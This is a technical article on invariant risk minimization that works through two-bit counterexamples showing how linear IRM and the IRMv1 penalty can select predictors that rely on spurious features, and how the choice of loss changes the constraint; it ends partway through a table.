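# Why exact invariant risk minimization can select non-invariant predictors

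## The objective and what "exact" means

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a method for training machine-learning models on data from several sources so that they rely only on patterns that hold in all of them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) as a remedy for spurious correlations, which help prediction in the training data but break down elsewhere. The method prompted much follow-up work, with mixed results. In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, concedes that there was limited evidence that it outperformed ordinary training.

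IRM as stated is a nested optimization problem that is hard to solve, so practitioners train on an easier substitute. This approximation only partly explains the disappointing results, though it is the usual explanation. In several small examples, solving the original problem exactly, usually with unlimited data, still produces a predictor that relies on an unstable pattern or generalizes badly.

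### Why train on several environments

Image classifiers often depend on the background. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave a commercial tagging service photographs of cows. It labeled a cow in a pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water, beach and seashore, and did not include "cow". The researchers also measured the effect under controlled conditions with wildlife cameras. A classifier's error rate was 19% at camera locations it had seen in training and 41% at new ones.

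Arjovsky and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which most training pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert. A network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it will fail on a cow standing on sand. Now suppose the pictures come from two countries, and perhaps 80% of the cow pictures from one show pasture, against 90% from the other. The link between green and "cow" is strong in both countries but varies in strength, while the link between the animal's shape and "cow" stays the same. Pooling and shuffling the two collections discards that information. IRM keeps them apart and uses the variation to identify which pattern to drop.

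As *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) points out, shape predicts "cow" perfectly and a green background does not, so with unlimited data ordinary training would rely on shape anyway. The cow on the beach is a problem of limited data and very flexible models. A test of whether IRM itself is sound with unlimited data therefore needs a noisy stable feature, so that the unstable feature can be the better predictor in training.

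### The two-level problem

An environment e is one joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y, such as the photographs from one country. A predictor f maps inputs to outputs, and its risk in environment e is its expected loss there:

> Rₑ(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from environment e.

A predictor f is trained on a few environments but may be tested on others, so the aim is to keep its worst-case risk low. This is the largest Rₑ(f) over all environments, seen and unseen. The baseline, empirical risk minimization (ERM), ignores which environment each example came from and minimizes the average training risk.

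IRM splits the predictor in two. A representation φ maps the input to features, and a classifier w maps the features to an output, so that f = w∘φ. (The word "classifier" is used for w even when the task is regression.) The problem that Arjovsky and colleagues posed is

> minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘φ) over φ and w, summing over the training environments,
>
> subject to w minimizing Rₑ(w̄∘φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e.

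The objective is to find the representation φ of the input with the lowest total risk, among those for which a single classifier w is optimal in each training environment separately. Here, "optimal" means that no other classifier on top of the same φ has lower risk in that environment. The problem has two levels because checking this constraint requires solving one minimization per environment inside the outer one.

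A regression example from the same paper illustrates the constraint. Let X1 be Gaussian with variance σ², let Y be X1 plus independent noise of variance σ², and let X2 be Y plus noise of variance 1. The variance σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X1 alone is 1 in both environments, so the representation φ(X) = X1 satisfies the constraint. The best coefficient from X2 alone is σ²/(σ² + ½), about 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second. No single classifier on X2 is optimal in both, so the constraint rules out φ(X) = X2, although X2 predicts Y far better than X1 does.

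A representation that discards all of the input can also pass, since a constant prediction may then be the best available in every environment. The outer minimization is meant to reject such useless solutions. It also selects among useful representations when several pass.

### Three problems under one name

The classifier w can range over different sets of functions, and the constraint can be hard or soft. These choices lead to three different problems, and researchers often call all three IRM.

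*Unrestricted IRM* is the problem as written above, with w ranging over all functions of the features.

*Linear IRM* keeps the hard constraint but lets w range over linear functions only. This simplifies it a great deal. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, who write the problem as IRM_S, proved that a linear w on many features yields exactly the same predictors as a single number w multiplying a single feature. Even that number is redundant. As *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) spells out, replacing the pair (w, φ) by (w/c, cφ) leaves the predictor unchanged, so one may fix w = 1 and let φ be the whole predictor f. For a convex, differentiable loss the constraint then becomes

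> the derivative of Rₑ(w·f) with respect to w is zero at w = 1, for every training environment e.

So a predictor passes if multiplying its output by a constant cannot lower its risk in any training environment.

*IRMv1* is the version that people train. It drops the hard constraint and adds the squared derivative to the objective:

> minimize Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ·(derivative of Rₑ(w·f) at w = 1)² ] over f.

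With the penalty weight λ at zero this is ERM, and as λ grows without limit it approaches linear IRM.

| Problem | Classifier w | Condition in each training environment | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted IRM | any function | no other function of φ(X) has lower risk | yes |
| Linear IRM | linear functions | no rescaling of the output has lower risk | yes |
| IRMv1 | fixed at 1 | penalty for violating the linear condition | no |

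The third problem therefore differs from the first in restricting classifiers to linear ones and in replacing true optimality with a penalty. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) also lists these two changes. The common complaint about the gradient penalty concerns the second change, but the restriction to linear classifiers already changes which predictors count as invariant, and no choice of λ can undo that.

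Every predictor that satisfies the unrestricted constraint also satisfies the linear one. If some multiple c·f had lower risk than f = w∘φ in one environment, the classifier c·w would beat w there, so w would not be optimal. But a predictor can satisfy the linear constraint without satisfying the unrestricted one. Arjovsky and colleagues recognized this danger and left open whether minimizing risk under the linear constraint could still select a non-invariant predictor. It can, even with only two binary inputs.

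Kamath and colleagues remark that earlier work used the names interchangeably, and later papers still do. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, use "IRM-v1" for both the hard linear constraint and the soft penalty. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, state the two-level problem but train text classifiers with IRMv1 and report the results as "IRM". When the test data reversed the shortcut, IRMv1 was more accurate than ERM in all nine of their settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. These results are evidence about IRMv1 with one linear layer on top of a frozen language model, and they don't show how the exact problem behaves.

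"Exact" here covers both unrestricted and linear IRM, using true expected risks rather than sample averages. Unless a case states otherwise, φ can be any function. The counterexamples differ in which version they apply to. One against linear IRM may not apply to unrestricted IRM, so it does not by itself refute the general idea.

In *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Toyota and Fukumizu (2023) proved that a solution of the two-level problem minimizes worst-case risk under certain conditions, including some on the training distributions and the dimension of the feature space. Any example in which a solution fails to minimize worst-case risk must therefore violate at least one of these conditions.

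### Invariance as agreement of conditional means

With an unrestricted classifier, simultaneous optimality has a simple equivalent for both the square loss, ½(ŷ − y)², and the logistic loss with labels y = ±1, log(1 + exp(−ŷy)). The factor ½ in the square loss is a convention that halves all the risks below.

**Claim.** Some classifier w is simultaneously optimal on φ if and only if, for every value z, E[Y | φ(X) = z] is the same in all training environments that produce z.

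**Proof.** Write mₑ(z) for E[Y | φ(X) = z] in environment e. Since w may be any function, its value at each z can be set separately from its values elsewhere. The risk Rₑ(w∘φ) is an average over z of the expected loss given φ(X) = z, so w is optimal in e exactly when w(z) minimizes that conditional loss at each z that e produces. For the square loss the unique minimizer is w(z) = mₑ(z). For the logistic loss it is

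> w(z) = log[(1 + mₑ(z)) / (1 − mₑ(z))],

which increases strictly with mₑ(z). Under either loss, equal means give equal minimizers and different means give different ones. If one w is optimal in two environments, their means must therefore agree at every shared z. Conversely, if the means agree wherever environments share a value, set w(z) to the common minimizer, using any environment that produces z. This w is optimal in all of them. ∎

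Arjovsky and colleagues gave the equivalence as the reason for their definition, and Kamath and colleagues gave this proof. If the features determine the label with certainty, the mean is ±1, the logistic formula is infinite and no minimizer exists. In that case, Kamath and colleagues require only that, for every ε > 0, some w comes within ε of the lowest possible risk in every environment at once.

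The means need to agree only at values of φ(X) that both environments produce, so a representation whose values never overlap across environments satisfies the condition automatically. For a two-valued label, the mean determines the whole distribution, so the condition requires the label to be independent of the environment given φ(X). Lopez-Paz gives the same condition for cross-entropy loss, of which the logistic loss is the two-class case. For a real-valued label under the square loss, the means can agree while the spread of Y around its mean changes from one environment to the next.

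The claim also shows how much weaker the linear condition is. Under the square loss, a predictor that passes the unrestricted constraint satisfies E[Y | f(X) = v] = v for each output value v, in every training environment. It is right on average whenever it outputs 0.3, and again whenever it outputs 0.8. The linear condition is

> E[f(X)·(f(X) − Y)] = 0 in every training environment,

a single equation per environment, in which an error at one output value can cancel an error at another. Huh and Baidya trace the failures of the linear version to this step.

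### The two-bit environments

Kamath and colleagues introduced a toy problem small enough to solve by hand. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. There are two inputs, each a noisy copy of the label:

> X1 = Y with probability 1 − α, and −Y with probability α;
>
> X2 = Y with probability 1 − β, and −Y with probability β.

The two errors are independent of each other and of Y. All environments share the same α but each has its own β, so X1 is the invariant feature and X2 is spurious. The problem is an abstraction of Colored-MNIST, a set of digit images that Arjovsky and colleagues tinted red or green for their training experiments. X1 stands for the digit and X2 for the colour.

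It is convenient to write a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β. These are the correlations of the two bits with the label: E[X1·Y] = a and E[X2·Y] = b, while E[X1·X2] = ab. A bit that is always right has correlation 1, a coin flip has 0, and a bit that is wrong more often than right has a negative correlation. The best prediction from both bits under the square loss is

> E[Y | X1 = x1, X2 = x2] = (a·x1 + b·x2) / (1 + ab·x1·x2).

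### A case where IRM works

The example uses α = 0.25, so a = 0.5. The training environments have β = 0.1 and β = 0.2, so b = 0.8 and b = 0.6, and the test environment has β = 0.9, so b = −0.8. X2 matches the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, compared with 75% for X1, but only 10% of the time at test. The loss is half the squared error, and data are unlimited.

ERM trains on the pooled data, which behave like one environment with β = 0.15 and b = 0.7. The formula gives a prediction of 1.2/1.35 ≈ 0.889 when both bits are +1, and −0.2/0.65 ≈ −0.308 when X1 = +1 and X2 = −1. Negating both bits negates the prediction. The prediction always has the same sign as X2, so ERM predicts the wrong sign on 90% of test cases, and its test risk is 0.985.

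Under unrestricted IRM, a representation passes only if the mean label given its value is the same in both training environments. With four possible inputs, a representation matters only through which inputs it merges. If it merges none, the mean label at (+1, +1) is 1.3/1.4 ≈ 0.929 in the first training environment and 1.1/1.3 ≈ 0.846 in the second, so it fails. Keeping only X2 also fails, because the means at X2 = +1 are 0.8 and 0.6. If it keeps only X1, the mean at X1 = +1 is 0.5 in both. Kamath and colleagues checked every possible way of merging the inputs and found three that pass: keep X1, keep the product X1·X2, or keep nothing. The product carries no information about Y, so the last two both lead to the constant prediction 0, with risk 0.5. Keeping X1 leads to f = 0.5·X1, with risk ½(1 − 0.25) = 0.375. Unrestricted IRM returns this predictor because its risk is lower. That risk does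 not depend on β, so it is 0.375 in every environment, including the test.

| Predictor | Risk at β = 0.1 | Risk at β = 0.2 | Risk at β = 0.9 (test) | Wrong sign at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.985 | 90% |
| 0.5·X1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 25% |
| Constant 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |

The price of invariance is visible in the first two columns: 0.5·X1 gives up a good deal of training performance.

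Linear IRM returns the same predictor, though here the argument takes more care. Start with predictors of the form f = w₁·X1 + w₂·X2. With a = 0.5 the linear condition reads

> w₁² + w₂² + b·w₁w₂ = 0.5·w₁ + b·w₂,

and it must hold for both b = 0.8 and b = 0.6. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves w₁w₂ = w₂, so either w₂ = 0 or w₁ = 1. The second option would require 1 + w₂² = 0.5, which is impossible. Hence w₂ = 0, and w₁ is 0 or 0.5. These are the two predictors that unrestricted IRM allows.

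A general function of two bits can also contain a constant c and a product term d·X1·X2, which allow more predictors to satisfy the linear condition. For example, a predictor that outputs 0.5 when X1 = +1 and 0 when X1 = −1 satisfies it, because no rescaling improves the predictor in any environment. It fails the unrestricted condition because the mean label at X1 = −1 is −0.5, not 0. Even in this favourable case, linear IRM therefore has a larger set of candidates than unrestricted IRM.

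None of the extra candidates wins. For a general f the linear condition in the two environments comes down to

> c² + d² + w₁² + w₂² = w₁/2 and cd = w₂(1 − w₁),

and the average training risk is ½(1 − w₁/2 − 0.7·w₂). The first equation forces w₁ to lie between 0 and ½. Since c² + d² is at least 2|cd|, which is at least |w₂|, it also forces |w₂| ≤ w₁(½ − w₁) ≤ ½(½ − w₁). So w₁/2 + 0.7·w₂ is at most 0.175 + 0.15·w₁, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 only at w₁ = ½ and w₂ = 0. That is 0.5·X1 again, with risk 0.375.

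This agreement depends on the parameter values. At α = 0.1, some predictors that use X2 satisfy the linear condition, and one of them has the lowest training risk. The other counterexamples change the loss function, the scale of the classifier, the training environments, or the number of invariant predictors to be ranked by training risk.

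## A linear classifier on two bits

In the last example, unrestricted and linear IRM returned the same predictor. Kamath and colleagues found that they return different predictors once the stable bit X1 becomes more reliable. Their counterexample has α = 0.1, so a = 0.8. The training environments have β = 0.2 and β = 0.25, so b = 0.6 and b = 0.5. The test environment again has β = 0.9, so b = −0.8. The loss is unchanged, and data are again unlimited.

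X1, the stable feature, now matches the label 90% of the time, while X2 matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. Because X1 is the better predictor in both, this case should be easier than the last one.

### What the three methods return

All three methods return an odd predictor, meaning that negating both bits negates the output. Any odd function of two bits is a weighted sum w₁·X1 + w₂·X2, so the two weights determine it.

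| Method | Output at X1 = +1, X2 = +1 | Output at X1 = +1, X2 = −1 | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.692 | 0.246 |
| Unrestricted IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Linear IRM | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.625 | 0.331 |

The ERM row follows from the formula for E[Y | X1, X2] with the pooled value b = 0.55. Unrestricted IRM returns a·X1 for the same reason as before. Linear IRM puts more weight on the spurious bit and less on the stable bit than ERM.

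| Predictor | Risk at β = 0.2 | Risk at β = 0.25 | Risk at β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.304 |
| Unrestricted IRM | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Linear IRM | 0.151 | 0.167 | 0.382 |
| Constant 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(Kamath and colleagues give 0.28 for ERM at test, but the ERM predictor they list has a risk of 0.30 there. The ranking is the same either way.)

As expected, unrestricted IRM has a somewhat higher training risk than ERM but a much lower test risk. The constraint in linear IRM raises training risk without lowering test risk. Linear IRM's risk is 0.25 − 0.165·b, against 0.216 − 0.110·b for ERM, so it beats ERM only where β is below about 0.195, and neither training environment is in that range. As β approaches 1, its risk rises to 0.415, compared with 0.326 for ERM and 0.18 for a·X1.

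Choosing a non-invariant predictor here distorts confidence but leaves accuracy unchanged. All three predictors have the same sign as X1, so each gets the label wrong 10% of the time in every environment. Huh and Baidya found in a close variant of the example that accuracy stays constant across environments whenever w₁ is larger than |w₂|, so counting errors cannot distinguish the invariant predictor from the others. An output f corresponds to a probability of (1 + f)/2 that the label is +1, and these probabilities are badly off at test. When X1 = +1 and X2 = −1, linear IRM gives the label +1 a probability of 65%, but the true probability is 99%. When both bits are +1, it gives 98%, but the true probability is 50%.

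### Solving the linear condition

For the square loss, linear IRM requires E[(f(X) − Y)·f(X)] = 0 in each training environment. With f = w₁·X1 + w₂·X2, the correlations a, b and ab give

> E[f²] = w₁² + w₂² + 2ab·w₁w₂ and E[f·Y] = a·w₁ + b·w₂,

so the condition is

> w₁² + w₂² + 2ab·w₁w₂ = a·w₁ + b·w₂.

It must hold for both training values of b. Subtracting one equation from the other and dividing by the difference between the two values leaves

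> 2a·w₁w₂ = w₂.

Either w₂ = 0 or w₁ = 1/(2a). If w₂ = 0, the condition reduces to w₁² = a·w₁, which gives the constant 0 and the invariant predictor a·X1. If w₁ = 1/(2a), then 2ab·w₁w₂ equals b·w₂, so those two terms cancel and b drops out of the equation:

> 1/(4a²) + w₂² = ½, so w₂ = ±√(½ − 1/(4a²)).

At a = 0.8 these extra solutions are

> f₊ = 0.625·X1 + 0.331·X2 and f₋ = 0.625·X1 − 0.331·X2.

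Linear IRM returns f₊. Kamath and colleagues first found the two predictors numerically. Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, then sent them this closed form.

The square root is real and non-zero only when 2a² > 1, which means α < 0.1464 or α > 0.8536. This is why f₊ and f₋ did not appear in the earlier example, where α was 0.25. The two ranges are symmetric because in the second, X1 is wrong so often that its negation is a reliable feature. At either cutoff, 1/(2a) equals a and w₂ is zero, so f₊ and f₋ both coincide with a·X1. They move away from it as X1, or its negation in the second range, becomes more reliable.

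Arjovsky and colleagues had already described how, under the square loss, each environment's condition on a linear predictor defines an ellipsoid through the origin, and the candidate predictors lie where all the ellipsoids intersect. With two weights the ellipsoids are ellipses, and in this example they all pass through the same four points.

The failure can also occur in regression. Huh and Baidya studied a problem in which the label is a direction on a circle, and each of two features either copies that direction or points at random. The stable feature copies it with probability 0.75, and the spurious feature copies it with probability 1 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other. The same four solutions appear, with 0.75 in place of a, and one of the two non-invariant solutions has a lower training risk than the invariant one. Kamath and colleagues also found a similar failure with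 the logistic loss.

### Why f₊ passes, and why it leans so hard on X2

When X2 becomes more reliable and b rises by δ, X2 agrees with the label more often, so E[f·Y] rises by w₂δ for any predictor that uses X2. X2 also agrees with X1 more often, which makes the output larger in magnitude on average, so E[f²] rises by 2a·w₁w₂δ. If w₁ = 1/(2a), the two increases are equal, and the condition E[f²] = E[f·Y] keeps holding as b varies.

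Huh and Baidya say the general weakness of the linear condition is that it equates two averages that can both depend on the environment. For f₊, the two averages are equal within each environment, but their shared value changes from 0.698 at β = 0.2 to 0.665 at β = 0.25.

Comparing the outputs of f₊ with the true conditional means shows which errors cancel.

| Input | Output of f₊ | Mean label at β = 0.2 | Mean label at β = 0.25 |
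|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = +1, X2 = +1 | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| X1 = +1, X2 = −1 | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.5 |

In both environments, the output is too large when the bits agree and too small when they disagree. An unrestricted classifier could correct each value separately, so f₊ fails the unrestricted condition. A linear classifier can only multiply all outputs by the same number. Scaling up would increase the error where the bits agree and reduce it where they disagree, and at f₊ these effects cancel exactly. Their respective contributions to E[(f − Y)·f] are +0.0069 and −0.0069 at β = 0.2, and +0.0182 and −0.0182 at β = 0.25.

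The size of w₂ follows from the requirement that rescaling the predictor cannot lower its risk. For this condition to hold as b varies, f₊ needs w₁ = 0.625, which is well below the 0.8 that is best for X1 alone. The predictor 0.625·X1 would therefore be too small, and scaling it up would lower its risk. The X2 term makes up the difference, so that w₁² + w₂² = ½. The size of w₂ doesn't depend on how informative X2 is, because its formula contains a but not b. ERM, in contrast, gives X2 less weight as b falls.

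There is another way to see why f₊ relies on X2 more than ERM does. The best predictor in a single environment satisfies

> w₁ + ab·w₂ = a and ab·w₁ + w₂ = b.

The weights of f₊ satisfy both equations when b = 2w₂ ≈ 0.661. So f₊ is the predictor ERM would learn from a single environment with β ≈ 0.169, where X2 is more reliable than in either training environment. ERM on the training data learns the predictor for their average, β = 0.225. The invariant predictor a·X1 is the ERM solution for β = 0.5, where X2 is useless, and f₋ is the solution for β ≈ 0.831.

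This fits the description of IRM in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022). A predictor that satisfies the original constraint is also a stationary point of the risk on some mixture of the training environments, with weights that sum to one but may be negative. Negative weights let the mixture lie outside the range of the training data, which is how IRM is supposed to extrapolate. For a·X1 the weights are −5 on the environment with β = 0.2 and 6 on the one with β = 0.25. For f₊ they are about 1.61 and −0.61. The linear condition therefore permits extrapolation towards environments where X2 is useless, as with a·X1, or towards ones where X2 is more predictive than in training, as with f₊. The outer minimization then selects the predictor with the lowest training risk, which here is f₊, the one that extrapolates in the wrong direction.

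### When the wrong solution wins

Any predictor that satisfies the linear condition has E[f²] = E[f·Y], so its risk simplifies to ½(1 − E[f·Y]). For a·X1 this is ½(1 − a²). For f₊ it is ½(½ − b·w₂). Averaging over training environments replaces b by its mean b̄, so f₊ has the lower training risk when b̄·w₂ > a² − ½. Substituting w₂ = √(2a² − 1)/(2a) gives

> b̄ > a·√(2a² − 1).

At a = 0.8 the right-hand side is 0.423, which corresponds to an average β of 0.288. Below that value, f₊ has lower training risk than a·X1. By symmetry, f₋ has lower training risk than a·X1 when the average β exceeds 0.712. Between these two thresholds, a·X1 has the lowest training risk of the four odd solutions. Kamath and colleagues had used numerical solutions to place the thresholds at about 0.28–0.29 and 0.71–0.72.

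The formulas also describe how the failure changes with α.

| α | w₁ of f₊ | w₂ of f₊ | f₊ beats a·X1 when average β is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.694 | 0.133 | 0.431 |
| 0.10 | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.288 |
| 0.05 | 0.556 | 0.437 | 0.146 |
| 0.01 | 0.510 | 0.490 | 0.030 |

As the stable bit becomes more accurate, the wrong solution relies more on X2 but is selected over a narrower range of β. For small α, the cutoff is close to 3α, so a spurious bit that is wrong almost three times as often as the stable one can still receive nearly equal weight. The weight on X2 never exceeds the weight on X1, so f₊ always has the sign of X1.

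Kamath and colleagues compared only odd predictors, which are easier to plot. But φ can be any function, so a full solution must also beat predictors of the form

> f = c + w₁·X1 + w₂·X2 + d·X1·X2.

For these, the linear condition in two environments becomes

> c² + d² + w₁² + w₂² = a·w₁ and 2a(w₁w₂ + cd) = w₂.

Dividing the second equation by a, then adding it to the first or subtracting it, gives

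> (w₁ + w₂)² + (c + d)² = a·w₁ + w₂/a,
>
> (w₁ − w₂)² + (c − d)² = a·w₁ − w₂/a.

Since c + d and c − d can take any values, a pair (w₁, w₂) is possible exactly when (w₁ + w₂)² ≤ a·w₁ + w₂/a and (w₁ − w₂)² ≤ a·w₁ − w₂/a. Each inequality describes a convex region, and the two boundaries cross at the four odd solutions. The average training risk is ½(1 − a·w₁ − b̄·w₂), so linear IRM picks the point in the overlap farthest in the direction (a, b̄).

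The predictor f₊ is a corner of this overlap. At a = 0.8, the two boundaries that meet there have outward normals (1.111, 0.661) and (−0.211, 0.661). A corner is the farthest point when the direction lies between its two normals. Here that requires b̄ ≥ 0.476, or an average β of at most 0.262. The training average is 0.225, so f₊ is the only exact solution of linear IRM over all functions of the two bits.

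The same test at the corner a·X1, where the normals are (a, 2a − 1/a) and (a, 1/a − 2a), gives a stricter requirement than the comparison of odd predictors did. The invariant predictor wins only if

> |b̄| ≤ |2a − 1/a|.

At α = 0.1 this means an average β between 0.325 and 0.675.

| Average training β (α = 0.1) | Solution of linear IRM |
|---|---|
| below 0.262 | f₊ |
| 0.262 to 0.325 | a predictor that is not odd and uses X2 |
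| 0.325 to 0.675 | a·X1 |
| above 0.675 | the mirror image of the first two rows |

Bottou's cutoff of α = 0.1464 applies only to odd predictors. When all functions are allowed, the failure also occurs at larger α. For example, with α = 0.2 and training β of 0.1 and 0.2, b̄ = 0.7 exceeds |2a − 1/a| = 0.467, so a·X1 is not the minimizer. The minimizer has w₁ = 0.574, w₂ = 0.028 and c = d = 0.085. Its average training risk is 0.318, compared with 0.320 for a·X1, a tiny difference but enough to change the result of exact minimization. Because |b̄| is always below 1, the invariant predictor is selected for every choice of β only when α lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Arjovsky and colleagues used α = 0.25 for Colored-MNIST, which is the lower end of that range.

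### More environments do not help

A natural response is to collect more environments. For any predictor f, the derivative that linear IRM sets to zero is an average over the eight combinations of X1, X2 and Y. The probability of each combination is a linear function of β, so the derivative has the form

> F(f) + β·G(f),

where F and G do not depend on the environment. If it is zero at two different values of β, then F(f) and G(f) are both zero, and the derivative is zero for every β. A predictor that passes in two environments therefore passes in all of them. Kamath and colleagues proved this for both the square loss and the logistic loss. A third training environment, or a thousandth, removes no candidate.

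Additional environments can change which candidate linear IRM selects, but only by changing the average β. If every training environment has β below 0.262, linear IRM returns f₊ however many environments there are. It recovers a·X1 only if X2 is close to uninformative on average across the environments, and in that case it improves little on ERM. At an average β of 0.5, ERM also returns a·X1.

The data contain enough information to find the invariant predictor. Kamath and colleagues also proved that, with any two distinct environments, only a·X1 and the constant 0 satisfy the constraint of unrestricted IRM. The linear condition does not use this information.

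Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear predictors, invariance across the training environments carries over to all environments if the training environments are numerous and diverse enough. Their theorem assumes that the label is a linear function of the stable features plus independent noise. The two-bit problem does not satisfy this assumption, because randomly flipping the sign of a bit is not the same as adding independent noise.

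Adding an environment where the two bits make correlated errors, but X1 keeps its usual relation to the label, could rule out f₊. The cancellation behind f₊ requires E[X1·X2] to equal a times E[X2·Y], which holds in the existing environments because the bits' errors are independent. In the new environment the equality would break and f₊ would fail the condition, but a·X1 would still pass.

### A classifier with more dimensions does not help

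If the representation were φ(X) = (X1, X2), a linear classifier on both features would give a stronger constraint than a single scaling factor. The best weights on the two bits are (0.665, 0.281) at β = 0.2 and (0.714, 0.214) at β = 0.25, so no single linear classifier is optimal in both environments, and this representation would violate the constraint.

But IRM also chooses φ, and φ can collapse the features onto a line. Let φ(X) = (f₊(X), 0). A linear classifier with weights (u₁, u₂) then outputs u₁·f₊(X), whatever u₂ is. The classifier can only rescale f₊, and no rescaling lowers the risk in either environment, so (1, 0) is optimal in both and f₊ satisfies IRM's constraint. The same construction works in any number of dimensions if φ multiplies f₊ by a fixed unit vector v and the classifier takes the inner product with v. Kamath and colleagues used this construction to prove that many-dimensional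 linear classifiers allow the same predictors as a single number w.

The collapse makes it easier for one classifier to be optimal in every environment at once, because a classifier that receives less information from φ has fewer alternatives. This particular collapse fails under unrestricted IRM, where the classifier can be any function. Since f₊ takes a different value at each of the four inputs, such a classifier could recover both bits from that value and improve on f₊.

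### Increasing the IRMv1 penalty makes things worse

As λ grows, the IRMv1 solution moves smoothly from ERM, a mediocre predictor here, to the linear IRM solution f₊, which is worse. Its weight on X2 rises from 0.246 to 0.331, and its test risk from 0.304 to 0.382. Kamath and colleagues computed this path by listing all odd stationary points of the objective, since gradient descent sometimes stops at a local minimum.

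The penalty needs a very large λ to have much effect, because ERM already comes close to satisfying the linear condition. Its derivative is about +0.0013 in one training environment and −0.0013 in the other. The penalty squares these values, so even λ = 1,000 adds only 0.0035 to ERM's total training risk of 0.311. f₊ incurs no penalty but has a total risk of 0.318, so its objective is lower than ERM's only when λ exceeds about 1,900. A practitioner who saw poor results at a moderate λ and raised it to enforce invariance more strictly would end up with a less invariant predictor.

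No value of λ makes a·X1 the best choice, because both f₊ and a·X1 have zero penalty and f₊ has the lower training risk. Chen and colleagues make this point with a wider pair of training environments, β = 0.11 and β = 0.4. At β = 0.4 the invariant predictor has a risk of 0.18, against 0.217 for f₊. But f₊ does so well at β = 0.11 that its average risk over the two environments is 0.169, still lower than the invariant predictor's.

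*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) also finds that reliance on a spurious feature need not fall steadily as the penalty grows. It expands the IRMv1 penalty for a single feature with coefficient k under the square loss. In each environment the penalty is λ·(k²·E[X²] − k·E[X·Y])², which contains a cubic term in k that is negative when k and E[X·Y] have the same sign, while the other terms are positive. The paper predicted from this that reliance on the feature could change non-monotonically with λ, with sharp drops at large λ, and its simulations with a simple two-layer model and small neural networks produced non-monotonic paths.

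## Changing the loss function

Linear IRM fails on the two-bit environments because it restricts the classifier w. Unrestricted IRM also fails on them under some loss functions. Its constraint is equivalent to requiring conditional means to agree across environments only for certain losses, such as the square and logistic losses. The definition of IRM allows any loss, and under other losses the constraint requires something else to agree.

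### What each loss compares

A loss *elicits* a property of a distribution if reporting that property minimizes the expected loss. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015) gives two standard examples: square loss elicits the mean, and absolute loss, |ŷ − y|, elicits the median. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025) lists two more. The 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, elicits the mode, or most likely value. The pinball loss, which is q per unit of error when the prediction is too low and 1 − q per unit when it is too high, elicits the q-th quantile.

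Several predictions can minimize the same loss. For example, if two labels are equally likely, either one minimizes the 0-1 loss. *Unifying Lower Bounds on Prediction Dimension of Consistent Convex Surrogates* (2021) therefore treats a property as the set of all minimizers.

When w is unrestricted, it can take any value at each z. So for any loss, one w is optimal in every training environment exactly when, for each z, a single output minimizes the expected loss given φ(X) = z in all the environments that produce z. These environments must share a value of the property that the loss elicits, but they may differ in every other respect.

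For a label that is +1 or −1 with mean m, the common losses compare the following:

| Loss | Formula | Best output |
|---|---|---|
| Square | ½(ŷ − y)² | m |
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−ŷy)) | log[(1 + m)/(1 − m)] |
| 0-1 | 1 if ŷ ≠ y, otherwise 0 | sign of m |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − ŷy) | sign of m |
| Absolute | \|ŷ − y\| | sign of m |

The optimal output determines m exactly for the first two losses, but only which label is more likely for the other three. For the hinge loss, the expected loss of an output ŷ between −1 and 1 is 1 − ŷm, which is lowest at the end of the interval that has the same sign as m. Moving outside the interval only increases the loss. On that interval the absolute loss also equals 1 − ŷy, so it has the same minimizer.

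Because the mean of a binary label determines its distribution, a representation that passes under square loss also passes under every other loss for which a minimizer exists. Switching from square loss to 0-1, hinge or absolute loss therefore removes no candidates, and it can add some, because a representation can pass under these losses but fail under square loss.

Some properties cannot be elicited directly by any loss. If one output minimizes the expected loss under two distributions, it also minimizes it under any mixture of them. As *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) explains, if two distributions have the same value of an elicitable property, their mixtures must have that value too. The variance violates this requirement. A label that is always +1 and a label that is always −1 both have variance 0, but an equal mixture has variance 1. So no loss with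 a single output can make IRM compare only variances. A loss can still capture the variance indirectly, by eliciting the mean and the second moment together. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021) proves that the mode of a continuous label is not elicitable either, even if its density has a single peak.

### Zero-one loss: IRM returns the ERM predictor

The next example is a new, unpublished calculation from the two-bit formulas. It keeps the settings in which IRM worked under square loss (α = 0.25, with β = 0.1 and β = 0.2 in training and β = 0.9 at test) and changes only the loss. Let φ be the full input, so that w receives both bits.

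| Input | Mean label at β = 0.1 | Mean label at β = 0.2 | More likely label in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = +1, X2 = +1 | 0.929 | 0.846 | +1 |
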